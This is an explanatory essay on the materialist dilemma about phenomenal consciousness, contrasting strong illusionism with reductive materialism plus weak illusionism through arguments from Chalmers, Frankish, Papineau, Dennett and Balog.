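# The materialist dilemma about consciousness: strong illusionism or reductive materialism with weak illusionism

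## Phenomenal consciousness, the hard problem and materialism

Materialism is the view that everything about the mind is physical or realized in the physical. Its most difficult case is consciousness in the sense of felt experience, such as the way a toothache hurts or a green field looks. Some materialists conclude that felt experience does not exist and only seems to. Others hold that it exists and is a physical process, but that introspection (awareness of one's own mental states) gives a misleading picture of it. According to one argument, a materialist must choose between these two positions. Philosophers disagree about whether that argument works and whether the two positions are distinct.

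### What phenomenal consciousness is

The word "consciousness" can mean the ability to tell stimuli apart, report information, pay attention, monitor one's own internal states or control one's behaviour. These abilities are functional, which means that each can be fully defined by its causes and effects. Phenomenal consciousness is, at least on first inspection, something different. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) uses the standard definition, on which a person or an animal is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be them, from the first-person point of view. Likewise, a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it.

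The phrase "something it is like" explains little on its own, so philosophers rely on examples. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, lists seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain, picturing the Eiffel Tower, feeling deep regret and thinking that one is late. By contrast, a person who is not thinking about Paris still believes that it is in France and would act on that belief, but there is nothing it is like to have the belief at that moment. Most philosophers accept that waking humans are phenomenally conscious and that trees and rocks are not. Many think that bats and cats may well be conscious too.

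A phenomenal property is the felt quality an experience is supposed to have, such as the way a toothache hurts. Philosophers also call these properties qualia (singular quale). A toothache also has functional features, such as making people hold their jaw, complain, lose concentration and call a dentist. One of the main disputes is whether the way it hurts is anything over and above these functional features.

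Some definitions of phenomenal properties assume more than others. Chalmers defines them as the properties that characterize a mental state by what it is like to be in it. He leaves open whether they are intrinsic, meaning that an experience has them independently of its relations to anything else. Other definitions are more demanding. Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, notes that philosophers sometimes describe phenomenal properties as simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private and immediately apprehended. Someone who denies that anything has all of these features may or may not be denying that experiences feel like something.

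### The hard problem

The hard problem is to explain why and how phenomenal consciousness accompanies physical processes. Chalmers contrasts it with what he calls the easy problems, which concern functions such as learning, memory, perceptual integration and verbal report. Some of these may take cognitive scientists a long time to solve. They are easy only in the sense that researchers know what kind of explanation to look for, which is a neural or computational mechanism that performs the function.

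Suppose that neuroscientists had explained every function connected with pain. They could trace the signal from the damaged tooth, show how the brain locates the damage, and explain why the patient groans and cannot read. It would still seem sensible to ask why any of this hurts, and why it does not all happen "in the dark", as Chalmers puts it, with no experience at all. Some materialists reply that the question only looks sensible, and that an explanation of the functions would leave nothing out. Chalmers argues against materialism, but both sides now accept his way of setting out the problem. The problem looks hard mainly because of three considerations.

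It seems impossible to tell from a physical account of the brain why a given brain process feels the way it does, or why it feels like anything. This is called the explanatory gap, a phrase that goes back to a 1983 paper by Joseph Levine. Chalmers turns the gap into an argument. He argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function (how things are arranged in space and time and what causal roles they play), and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness, so no physical account can explain it. To conclude that materialism is false, one also needs the premise that whatever can't be physically explained is not physical. Many materialists who accept the gap reject that premise.

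The philosopher Frank Jackson imagines a colour scientist, Mary, who knows everything there is to know about the physical processes involved in colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If that is a new fact, then the physical facts are not all the facts, because she already knew all the physical ones. Chalmers mentions a similar real case, that of Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision and whose own retinas lacked cones, the cells on which colour vision depends.

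A philosophical zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person that has no consciousness at all. It behaves exactly as the person does, but there is nothing it is like to be it. The zombie argument's first premise is that zombies are conceivable, meaning that even careful reflection finds no contradiction in the idea. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, and the argument does not require that they do. The second premise is that if zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible: there could have been a world containing them, perhaps with different laws of nature. If a world could match ours in every physical respect and yet lack consciousness, then consciousness must be something additional to the physical. As the philosopher Saul Kripke put it, after creating the physical processes God would have had more work to do to create consciousness.

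Chalmers points out that all three arguments have the same structure. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe and Q some truth about phenomenal consciousness, such as that someone is in pain. Each argument starts from a gap in knowledge: nobody could explain Q in terms of P, deduce Q from P, or rule out P without Q by reasoning alone. The conclusion is that there is also a gap in reality, so that P could be true while Q was false. Materialism requires that P necessitate Q, meaning that Q is true in every possible world where P is true. A materialist therefore has to deny either the gap in knowledge or the inference from it to a gap in reality.

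### Materialism and reduction

Materialism is also called physicalism. Frankish counts a property as physical if it is identical with a microphysical property or realized in microphysical properties, so pain could be physical even if the word "pain" never appears in the equations of physics. Digestion, for example, is realized in different organs and different chemistry in different animals, so it is not identical with any single physical structure. A physiologist can still explain how any particular animal digests its food by citing only its physical parts and what they do.

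Reduction is often a matter of identity, and the standard example is water. People had a concept of water, roughly the clear liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain, long before anyone had the concept of H2O. Chemists had to discover that water and H2O are the same substance, because no one could have learned this just by thinking about the word "water". Since they are the same substance, there is no further question of how H2O produces water. Reductive materialism applies this model to experience. It holds that phenomenal consciousness exists and is identical with some physical or functional state (a functional state is one defined by its causal role). Pain and a certain kind of brain activity, for instance, would be the same thing described in two ways.

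Materialists' reasons for expecting consciousness to be physical include an argument from the physical causes of behaviour and the success of physical explanation elsewhere. They often cite life as a precedent, since vitalists once held that no physical account could explain living things. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, and that this doubt faded once biologists found mechanisms that did. With consciousness, one can grant that physical mechanisms perform every function and still doubt that they explain it. This difference weakens the precedent but does not show that materialism is false, because consciousness could be an unusual case and still be physical.

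### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish sorts theories of consciousness by the ways people might respond to any phenomenon that doesn't seem to fit current science. His example is psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. Investigators faced with an apparent case could accept the power as real and revise physics to include psychic forces. They could accept it as real but argue that it works through known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that nobody has the power and try to find out how the trick works.

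Radical realists accept that phenomenal consciousness is real and choose to revise science, because they believe nobody can explain consciousness without radical innovation in theory. This group, as Frankish defines it, includes dualists, who hold that consciousness is non-physical; neutral monists, who hold that mind and matter both derive from something that is neither; mysterians, who think the explanation may lie beyond human understanding; and those who look to new physics.

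Conservative realists hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and expect to explain it in physical terms, using present cognitive science or a modest extension of it. Most materialist theories take this position. Many conservative realists add that introspection misleads people about some features of experience, for instance by making it seem non-physical or intrinsic. This view, called weak illusionism, is still a form of realism because it accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists.

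Illusionists in Frankish's sense, or strong illusionists, deny that experiences have phenomenal properties. They agree with radical realists that such properties would be deeply anomalous, and with conservative realists that science needs no upheaval. They reconcile these views by treating the properties as illusory, and must then explain why experiences seem to have them. They can still accept that people have sensations in the functional sense, and that something happens in a person who reports a pain. The analogy with psychokinesis is limited, because nobody can check introspection from another vantage point in the way a conjuror's audience can look behind the stage.

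### Type-A and type-B materialism

Chalmers classifies theories differently, by their response to the arguments about the explanatory gap, Mary and zombies. Type-A materialists deny any real gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about consciousness. They hold that zombies are not conceivable on careful reflection, and that Mary learns no new fact when she leaves her room, though she may gain an ability, such as recognizing red by sight. They also hold that once scientists have solved the easy problems, no hard problem is left.

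Type-B materialists accept that there is a gap in our knowledge but deny that there is one in reality. They hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible, just as water without H2O is impossible. In their view, Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that there is H2O in a glass might come to know that there is water in it. Chalmers also recognizes type-C materialists, who think that the gap is deep at present but that later thinkers will close it.

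Chalmers's main objection to type-B materialism is that the comparison with water fails. Given a complete physical description of the world, Mary could work out which substance fills the lakes, falls as rain and boils in kettles, and so deduce that water is H2O. Type-B materialists accept that she could not deduce what red looks like in this way. The identity between an experience and a brain state would then be a basic principle that cannot be derived from the physical facts. Chalmers argues that such principles elsewhere in science are fundamental laws, and that laws connect distinct things. Some type-B materialists reply that identities need no explanation. Others attribute Mary's inability to make the deduction to the peculiar nature of phenomenal concepts, which people use to think of their experiences by how they feel.

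The two classifications do not match exactly. Strong illusionism is a type-A view, since anyone who denies that phenomenal facts exist also denies that Mary was missing one. But type A also includes people who say that consciousness exists and define it in functional terms. For example, Fred Dretske's theory treats experience as a way of representing the world. Chalmers classifies it as type A, while Frankish counts representational theories as conservative realism. Chalmers regards the difference between those who define consciousness functionally and those who deny it exists as largely verbal, because both groups accept the functional capacities and reject anything further. Type-B materialists, in contrast, are realists about phenomenal consciousness and do not define it functionally.

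### How professional philosophers divide

The best evidence about the popularity of these positions comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, which surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and, most recently, in 2020. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, about 23% of those invited. The figures below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, give the share of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Some chose more than one answer, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

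| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 51.9%; non-physicalism 32.1%; other 16.6% | 1,733 |
| Which theory of consciousness? | Functionalism 33.0%; dualism 22.0%; identity theory 13.3%; panpsychism 7.5%; eliminativism 4.5%; other 29.1% | 1,020 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%; no 29.8%; other 8.0% | 998 |
| Are zombies conceivable or possible? | Inconceivable 16.4%; conceivable but not possible 36.5%; possible 24.4%; other 24.2% | 1,610 |

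Functionalists identify conscious states with functional states, and identity theorists identify them with brain states. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Eliminativists deny that consciousness exists, so eliminativism is the listed option closest to strong illusionism. However, its 4.5% may not match the share of strong illusionists. The questionnaire did not offer illusionism as an answer, and Frankish thinks the word "eliminativism" has misleading associations, so some who share his view may have chosen functionalism or "other".

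The answers about zombies correspond roughly to Chalmers's types. More than twice as many philosophers gave the type-B answer, "conceivable but not possible", as gave the type-A answer, "inconceivable". The answers about the hard problem suggest a similar pattern, but fewer philosophers answered that question, and many of them had volunteered to answer extra ones. If those who answered resemble the rest, at least one philosopher in seven accepts both that the mind is physical and that there is a hard problem of consciousness.

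## Why materialists seem to face a choice between two views

Materialists have a strong argument that experiences are physical, but many people who accept it still find its conclusion hard to believe. This conflict leads to the choice between strong illusionism and reductive materialism with weak illusionism.

### The causal argument for materialism

When someone with a toothache presses a hand to their jaw, the pain seems to help cause the movement. A physiologist could also trace the movement back through muscle contractions and nerve signals to earlier events in the brain, apparently without running out of physical causes. If those physical events are enough to move the hand, it is hard to see what the pain contributes, unless it is one of them.

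David Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, thinks that reasoning of this kind explains why materialism became the dominant view in the twentieth century. In the version that *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* takes from his work, the argument has three premises, which in simplified form are:

1. Conscious events have physical effects.
2. All physical effects have sufficient physical causes.
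3. The physical effects of conscious events do not always have two independent causes.

If a pain moves the hand, a brain process is sufficient to move it, and the movement does not have two independent causes, then the pain must be that brain process or part of it.

Common sense supports the claim that conscious events have physical effects. Frankish points out that sensations entice, guide and warn people, and that remembering or expecting them strongly motivates people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* entry reports that most psychologists accept that the mind affects the body, but that a small and growing number of researchers do not. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, drawing on work by Benjamin Libet, argued that consciously willing an action does not cause it. Even if he was right about willing, pain might still have physical effects, such as making people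 hold their jaws.

Some philosophers accept epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious experiences are by-products of the brain and have no physical effects. Papineau objects that this view arguably undermines itself, because it implies that experiences don't influence what epiphenomenalists believe about them. Aydede and Güzeldere (2001), in *Consciousness, Conceivability Arguments, and Perspectivalism*, ask how anyone could come to know about properties that affect nothing, and whether true beliefs about experience would then be a matter of luck. They admit that epiphenomenalists have replies and that these objections are not conclusive.

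The causal closure of the physical is the claim that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes. A version that allows for chance holds that earlier physical events fix the probability of every physical event. Papineau stresses that scientists came to accept closure quite recently. From Newton's time until the twentieth century, they were willing to add chemical, magnetic and vital forces to gravity and impact, and had no objection in principle to mental forces. By the mid-twentieth century, research on the electrochemistry of neurons had convinced most scientists that no separate mental forces act in the brain. The familiar arguments for materialism date from the same period.

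The support for closure is therefore inductive. Nobody has traced every physical cause of a human action, and a dualist can hold that scientists have yet to detect a mental influence. Papineau also appeals to the conservation of energy and the lack of evidence for any special mental energy. Sophie Gibb argues that a dualist can reject one of the assumptions of this defence. Still, anyone who denies closure has to expect that some neurons fire without sufficient physical causes, and neuroscientists have not found any that do.

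The premise about independent causes rules out a kind of coincidence, which Sundström (2007), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, illustrates with a person who dies when two bullets enter their heart at the same time. Such deaths are possible, but it would be strange if every wince and groan also had two separate causes. People would then have winced and groaned just as much without the pain.

The argument does not rely on the older objection to Descartes that mind and matter are too different to interact. It shows at most that pain is some physical property, and as Sundström notes, it does not show which one.

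The argument also does not lead directly to strong illusionism. If phenomenal properties do not exist, they have no effects, so strong illusionists must reject the premise that conscious events have physical effects, at least if "conscious" means phenomenally conscious. They can still use closure against dualists. To account for the apparent power of feelings, Frankish suggests that phenomenal properties affect people the way stories and ideas do, in that people represent them and react to what they represent, whether or not it exists.

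### Why the hard problem keeps its pull

Accepting the causal argument does not usually make the hard problem go away. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau called the argument's support for materialism "definitive", but granted, as Sundström reports, that it "seems absurd" to identify conscious states with material ones.

Most identities stop seeming strange once people have enough evidence for them. Someone who learns that table salt is sodium chloride, or that lightning is an electrical discharge, does not keep asking why the two occur together. But people who learn that pain always accompanies the firing of certain neurons, and has the same causes and effects, still want to know why that firing hurts.

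Chalmers says this explanatory gap arises because nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths. Papineau replies that many other identities cannot be deduced this way either, yet they puzzle nobody. Physics alone does not imply that Cary Grant was Archie Leach, but people who learn that he was do not feel that anything is left to explain. Nineteenth-century chemists did not deduce from physical theory that salt is sodium chloride either. They identified the two because they were always found together and had some of the same causes and effects.

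Papineau's own explanation is that nobody, including materialists like himself, fully believes that experiences are physical. He calls this resistance the intuition of distinctness. Someone who half believes that pain and neural firing are two things will naturally wonder why they go together. As evidence, he notes that even materialists often say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it, though nobody would say that sodium chloride gives rise to salt. He also points out that nearly everyone can make initial sense of a zombie, whereas the idea of Marilyn Monroe existing without Norma Jean Baker baffles anyone who knows that they were the same woman.

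If Papineau is right, the hard problem could remain compelling even if materialism were true. This does not show that materialism is true, because people might also resist it for good reasons. Sundström contrasts Papineau's explanation with one suggested by Thomas Nagel, who compared materialism today to an early Greek philosopher claiming that matter is energy. The claim would have been true, but nobody at the time would have had the concepts to understand how it could be.

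### Four claims that cannot all be true

The conflict is among four claims. This formulation is reconstructed from several philosophers' arguments.

- (a) Phenomenal consciousness exists.
- (b) Everything about the mind is physical.
- (c) Phenomenal properties are as introspection presents them.
- (d) No physical property is like that.

According to (a), a toothache really does have a felt quality, the way it hurts. Suppose that introspection presents this quality as something simple, whose whole nature is plain to the person who feels it. According to (c), the quality really is like that. But any physical property that might be the hurting, such as a pattern of activity in many neurons, is complex, and the sufferer doesn't know most of its nature, so it is not like that, as (d) says. The way the toothache hurts is therefore not physical, which contradicts (b).

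A materialist accepts (b). Denying (a) leads to strong illusionism, which holds that the toothache has no such felt quality and that introspection only represents it as having one. Denying (c) leads to weak illusionism, which holds that the toothache does have a felt quality, and that the quality is physical, but that introspection misrepresents it, for example by making something complex seem simple.

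Strong illusionists can accept (c) if it means only that a property must be as introspection presents it to count as phenomenal. They can then say that no property meets this condition. Weak illusionists think the condition is too strict. On their view, a property can be the felt quality of pain without having every feature it seems to have. They must also hold that introspection is wrong about the features that no physical property could have, because even a dualist can accept that introspection is sometimes wrong, for example that people overestimate how much detail they see at the edge of their vision.

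The zombie argument can lead to the same choice. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Katalin Balog (2023) explains that strong illusionists reverse the argument by keeping its premises about zombies, adding that materialism is true, and concluding that people are not phenomenally conscious. Balog, a type-B materialist, rejects both arguments because she denies that being able to conceive of zombies shows that they are possible.

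### Whether a materialist has a third option

A materialist who takes Balog's side might also deny (d), the claim that no physical property is like that. On this view, introspection leaves out what experience is made of but does not misrepresent it. Someone who looks at a glass of water sees a clear liquid and does not see the molecules. Their perception is incomplete without being false. It would be false if the water looked as though it had no molecules.

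Aydede and Güzeldere defend this option. When Mary first sees red, they say, she is directly aware of the quality of her experience, but this awareness does not present the quality as physical or functional, "or for that matter, as anything else". It is hard to see how the quality could be physical because her awareness does not present it as having parts, but it might have parts that she is not aware of. Balog argues similarly in *Illusionism's discontent* that a person who attends to a pain grasps what it is like but does not learn what it consists of, because having a state and analysing it into components are different activities.

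People easily confuse an incomplete presentation with a false one. David Armstrong's *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) uses a stage trick to explain how this might happen. A cloth hides a woman's head, and the audience seems to see a headless woman. Armstrong thought that people similarly go from not being aware of experience as a brain process to seeming to be aware that it is *not* a brain process. He concluded that we should expect this illusion if materialism is true. Since he accepts that there is an illusion, his account fits weak illusionism better than it fits the denial of (d).

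Chalmers objects that missing information does not usually have this effect. If one person's head hides another's, the person behind does not look headless. Someone may not know how the processes on their computer work, but those processes do not seem non-physical. Beliefs do not seem physical in introspection, but they do not seem non-physical in the way experiences do either. So if experiences do seem non-physical, something more has to explain it.

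Frankish argues that people think of a toothache as having a felt quality. If introspection presented it merely as a "bare something", which might or might not have such a quality, people would have no trouble believing that it was physical, but they do. Materialists then have to explain how the felt quality could be physical, or accept that introspection misrepresents the toothache.

This is a good objection to the claim that introspection gives people no idea of what their experiences are like. It is weaker against Balog, who holds that people have a substantial grasp of how pain feels but that this grasp leaves open whether pain is physical. People might then resist materialism for another reason, such as the dualist habits of thought Papineau describes. Balog still needs to explain how the hurting could be a physical property. Papineau thinks identities need no explanation, and a materialist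 who follows Nagel could say that people do not yet have the right concepts.

So materialists do not logically have to choose between the two forms of illusionism. They can hold that experience exists and that introspection is accurate in what it reveals, even if it does not reveal everything. Whether this is plausible depends partly on how much introspection reveals.

### Whether introspection reveals the whole nature of experience

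According to the thesis of revelation, having an experience puts a person in a position to know its whole nature. Daniel Stoljar (2005), in *Lewis On Revelation*, contrasts experiences with diamonds, which someone can carry in their pocket without being in a position to know what diamonds essentially are. If revelation is true, anyone who has a toothache is in a position to know what a toothache essentially is.

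Michelle Liu (2021), in *Revelation and the intuition of dualism*, gives a more exact version, in which knowing the essence of a property means knowing a truth that defines it. For example, "Being triangular is having a three-sided closed shape" defines being triangular, while "Being triangular is having whatever shape makes something a triangle" is true but doesn't define it. Revelation then implies that people who feel pain are in a position to know a truth that defines the way it hurts, though they may be able to express it only as "the pain is like this".

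Revelation leads quickly to the conclusion that experience is not physical. Suppose that the way a toothache hurts is essentially the firing of certain neurons. If revelation is true, anyone with a toothache is in a position to know this just by having it. But people had toothaches long before anyone knew about neurons, and having them did not put anyone in a position to find out. So the way a toothache hurts is not essentially the firing of neurons, and the same reasoning applies to any other physical property. Colin McGinn's *An Argument Against Materialism* uses a similar argument to reject materialism. David Lewis, a materialist, agreed that revelation and materialism conflict, but rejected revelation instead.

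The argument assumes that the same property cannot have two quite different definitions, one physical and one in terms of how it feels. Liu defends this assumption by arguing that the hurting seems to have no internal structure, while its physical definition would describe a complex structure. But some philosophers think revelation is compatible with materialism. Kelly Trogdon argues that the direct argument from revelation fails, although revelation may still undermine the attempt to explain the gap using phenomenal concepts.

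If revelation and this assumption are both true, a materialist cannot avoid the dilemma by denying (d), because introspection could not leave out the physical nature of an experience. Without revelation, defenders of (d) have to find a positive feature of experience that no physical property has, such as simplicity. They also have to show that introspection presents experience as simple, rather than just failing to present it as complex.

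Even many materialists find revelation intuitive, since it is hard to see what could be hidden in a pain that one is feeling. Papineau thinks the idea is tempting because people who think about a pain often have the pain at the time, or imagine it. But having an experience does not mean knowing everything about its nature. He argues that every ordinary way of getting information is fallible and partial, so it would be mysterious if introspection were guaranteed to reveal everything essential about an experience. Defenders of revelation can appeal to acquaintance, a direct awareness of experience that does not depend on a representation that could be wrong. Papineau answers that this does not explain how acquaintance could reveal so much. Stoljar, in *The Argument from Revelation*, also thinks there is no reason to believe the thesis.

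Liu argues that revelation is part of people's ordinary conception of experience, and that this helps to explain why they resist materialism. Even if revelation is false, its place in that conception could be a problem for materialists who deny (d). If a toothache seems to reveal its whole nature but does not, then introspection is misleading, at least about how much it reveals, and these materialists would be weak illusionists. They could avoid this conclusion by saying that revelation is a mistaken theory about introspection and not part of how a toothache seems.

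### Whether the mistake lies in introspection or in later judgement

Any materialist who thinks that experiences seem non-physical has to say where the mistake comes in. François Kammerer's *Does the explanatory gap really arise from a fallacy?* distinguishes fallacy accounts from introspective illusion accounts. According to a fallacy account, people are generally right about which experiences they are having, and go wrong only when they reason about what those experiences are. Papineau, for example, suggests that thinking of a pain by how it feels tends to bring a faint copy of the pain to mind. Thinking about neurons does not, so people wrongly conclude that thoughts about neurons must leave the pain out.

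On an introspective illusion account, introspection itself misrepresents experience, much as perception misrepresents objects in a visual illusion. Derk Pereboom, for example, suggests that introspection may present experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. People who conclude that nothing physical has that nature are then reasoning correctly from a false appearance. So this account accepts (d), whereas a fallacy account can treat (d) as the mistaken conclusion.

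Kammerer favours introspective illusion accounts because he thinks the reasoning that leads people to distinguish pain from brain states looks more like valid reasoning than a typical fallacy. Chalmers adds that philosophers usually find it easy to avoid the sort of fallacy Papineau describes. He also repeats Sundström's objection that Papineau's theory predicts puzzlement where there is none. For example, someone can easily accept that pain is their brother's least favourite state, even though the words "my brother's least favourite state" do not bring pain to mind.

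The intuition's persistence may also be evidence for an introspective illusion. Frankish notes that becoming an illusionist does not change how experiences seem, just as knowing about a visual illusion does not make it disappear. But this evidence is not decisive, because habits of thought can persist too. Papineau suggests that several sources of dualist thinking reinforce one another, so correcting one leaves the others in place. It may also be hard to separate introspection from judgement. Frankish leaves open whether introspection produces something like an inner perception that people then base their judgements on, or directly disposes people to make those judgements.

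An error in introspection itself is the more serious problem for a materialist who believes that phenomenal consciousness exists. Kammerer points out that if phenomenal states are by definition exactly as introspection presents them, and introspection is systematically wrong, then nobody is ever in a phenomenal state. This conclusion is strong illusionism, so a weak illusionist needs a less demanding definition, on which a physical state can be phenomenally conscious without having all the features introspection attributes to it.

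## Strong illusionism: phenomenal consciousness does not exist

Strong illusionists deny that anything has phenomenal properties, whether physical or non-physical. Frankish allows that such properties may exist, much as being a unicorn may be a property that no animal has, but he claims that nothing in our world has them.

Frankish proposed the name "illusionism", but the idea is older. In 1956 U. T. Place, an early defender of the theory that experiences are brain processes, called phenomenal properties "mythological". Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, began arguing against qualia in the late 1970s.

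### Dennett's case against qualia

The title of Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) comes from a joke dictionary in which "to quine" means to deny resolutely that something real or important exists. According to Dennett, philosophers have traditionally taken qualia to be ineffable (nobody can fully describe them to someone else), intrinsic, private (nobody else can check them), and directly apprehensible by the person who has them. Dennett grants that conscious experiences exist and have properties, but denies that any of those properties has these features. He thinks the everyday idea of qualia is too confused to refute formally, so he uses imagined cases to test readers' intuitions about it.

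Dennett considers a person who wakes to find that grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. Nobody else notices a change, so the person concludes that a surgeon has inverted their colour qualia overnight. Dennett points out that two operations could have had this effect. One would swap signals early in the visual pathway, for example in the optic nerve, and so invert the qualia. The other would leave that pathway alone and invert the memory links that the brain uses to compare today's colours with earlier ones, which on the usual assumptions about qualia would leave the qualia unchanged. The person would be equally startled either way, and could not tell by introspection which operation had taken place.

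In another case, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, loved Maxwell House coffee when they joined the company and now dislike it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different, because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or a later stage of tasting. Either could be mistaken. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may misremember how the coffee used to taste.

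Tests could provide some evidence. If Chase cannot recognize a coffee that he sipped minutes earlier, there is little reason to trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. But behaviour reflects both the taste and Chase's reaction to it, so it is hard to tell how much each has changed. Brain research might not settle this either, because scientists could know every step between the tongue and the verdict without knowing at which step the quale appears. Chase's own judgement is no better evidence, since it also depends on both the taste and his reaction.

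Dennett thinks this leaves believers in qualia with two unattractive options. If a quale is separate from a person's reactions to it, Chase cannot tell by introspection whether his has changed, so people lack the direct access to qualia they thought they had. If disliking a taste changes the taste, as experienced beer drinkers might say, the quale depends partly on the drinker's attitudes and is not intrinsic. Dennett concludes that people never had a clear idea of what they meant by "that taste" and that there are no qualia.

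The cases do not support such a strong conclusion. Both depend on memory, and Chase might know how the coffee tastes now without being able to compare it with the coffee of six years ago. Dennett asks what the point of claiming this knowledge is if it implies nothing about whether the taste has changed. But someone can know what is in front of them without knowing whether it was different before.

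Dennett later used an example that involves much shorter periods. In change blindness experiments, a colour in a picture keeps changing, but people fail to notice because a blank screen briefly interrupts each change. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, explains why this is awkward for phenomenal realists. If they say the viewer's phenomenal properties changed unnoticed, people can be wrong about their own experience from one moment to the next. If they say these properties didn't change until the viewer noticed the colour changing, phenomenal properties look like products of judgement.

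Many materialists can accept that phenomenal properties change without the subject noticing. They then deny that we have direct and infallible access to experience but still believe that experience exists, which is a form of weak illusionism. Dennett did not think the choice between eliminating qualia and reducing them to something physical mattered much. In an endnote, he described it as often best seen as a tactical issue about how to correct a confused idea most effectively.

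### What strong illusionists deny and what they keep

Frankish introduces the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. On his view, experiences have these properties instead of phenomenal ones. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically causes people to represent their experience as having phenomenal redness. It might be a complicated mixture of properties with nothing in common except this effect.

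When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their visual system enters a state that carries information about the tomato's colour and position. This state affects their attention, memory, emotions and behaviour, and the person can become aware of it by introspection. Strong illusionists accept all of this but deny that the state has the felt redness that introspection attributes to it. They must also deny that the introspective representation has a felt quality of its own. Otherwise, they would be explaining one phenomenal property with another.

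For the same reason, Frankish (2024) defines "illusion" functionally in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*. A person under the illusion of perceiving something reacts as they would if they really perceived it, and tends to believe it is real. Someone who thinks seeming to feel pain already involves a felt quality will reject this definition.

Frankish says that his view does not deny the existence of pain. He compares himself to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures. In Frankish's view, people can agree on examples of pain, such as the state someone enters when punched on the nose, and still disagree about what that state is. The comparison works only if the felt quality of pain, like the divine origin of epilepsy, is part of a theory about something that people can identify without that theory. Phenomenal realists reply that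 the felt quality is what they were identifying in the first place.

### The impossible triangle and King Lear

The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three solid bars that appear to join in a way that is impossible in three-dimensional space. The psychologist Richard Gregory created a real object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle and like an ungainly structure from most others. Nicholas Humphrey, another psychologist, suggested that consciousness similarly depends on a brain state that looks unremarkable from outside but seems phenomenal to the person introspecting it.

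Frankish uses this example to answer James Tartaglia, a fellow illusionist who doubts that phenomenal concepts could represent brain states while misdescribing them so badly. No physical object fits the concept of a Penrose triangle, but people who apply the concept to what they see are responding to a definite kind of object, the kind Gregory made. The best way to tell such objects from similar ones is to check whether they produce the illusion, because they may have nothing else in common. Similarly, the concept of phenomenal redness could be useful for tracking a mixed collection of physical properties even if nothing is phenomenally red.

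The example shows that a concept can track something real while radically misdescribing it, but it doesn't explain how people could have acquired the concept of phenomenal redness. The concept of a Penrose triangle is made up of ideas that apply to real things, such as bars and corners. Balog argues that phenomenal concepts are too simple and direct to have been built this way. She thinks that if nothing has ever had phenomenal redness, it would take a miracle for introspection to represent it so vividly, and without that miracle the representations would be meaningless.

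Frankish suggests, as one possibility, that phenomenal concepts combine a general idea of a simple, inner quality that people know immediately with an ability to recognize a particular sensory state. The result would be a thought such as "this kind of phenomenal property". Frankish compares it to a gullible guest at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest's words have meaning even though there is no ectoplasm. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that phenomenal concepts are meaningless, but it does not explain why red seems to have the particular quality it does.

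Frankish uses an example from *King Lear* to explain what people are talking about when they describe their feelings. Lucy watches the play and says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Nobody on the stage was in anguish, and the actor's words and gestures were not themselves heart-breaking. Lucy is talking about the anguish of a fictional character. Frankish thinks that when people talk about how experiences feel, they are likewise talking about the qualities that introspection represents, not the brain processes that cause people to represent them. Unlike Lucy, most people do not realize that they are talking about a fiction.

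He therefore sees no need for people to stop talking about their feelings in everyday life, but he thinks scientists should treat descriptions of phenomenal properties as fictions that offer clues about the brain. One difficulty with the comparison is that the play really moves Lucy, and a phenomenal realist will say that being moved feels like something. Frankish has to explain her reaction in functional terms too.

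### Two meanings of "what it is like" and the zombie question

Strong illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, and phenomenal consciousness is often defined as there being something it is like to be in a state. Frankish argues that they can still accept that there is something it is like to taste coffee, because the phrase has two senses. In the usual sense, an experience is like something because it has phenomenal properties. In the second sense, it is like something because the person represents it through introspection, just as a tomato is like something to a person who represents it through sight. Illusionists accept that experiences are like something in the second sense, but hold that introspection misrepresents them as having phenomenal properties.

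Frankish uses this distinction to answer whether people are zombies. If a zombie is a being without phenomenal consciousness, illusionists have to say that everyone is a zombie. But philosophers usually add that zombies have no inner life, and Frankish denies that people lack one. A physical duplicate of a person would have the same introspective mechanisms, and so the same inner life in the functional sense. He suspects that people who imagine a zombie with no inner life are imagining a creature with different introspective capacities. He says that if they knew everything about a person's sensory states, reactions and introspective access, they could not clearly imagine a creature that had all these but lacked an inner life like ours.

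Balog objects that this just redefines "what it is like" as a decorative way of talking about function and representation. She also sees a contradiction, because Frankish treats the conceivability of zombies as evidence for illusionism but now seems to say that zombies are inconceivable. If they are, she argues, realist materialists have much less to worry about.

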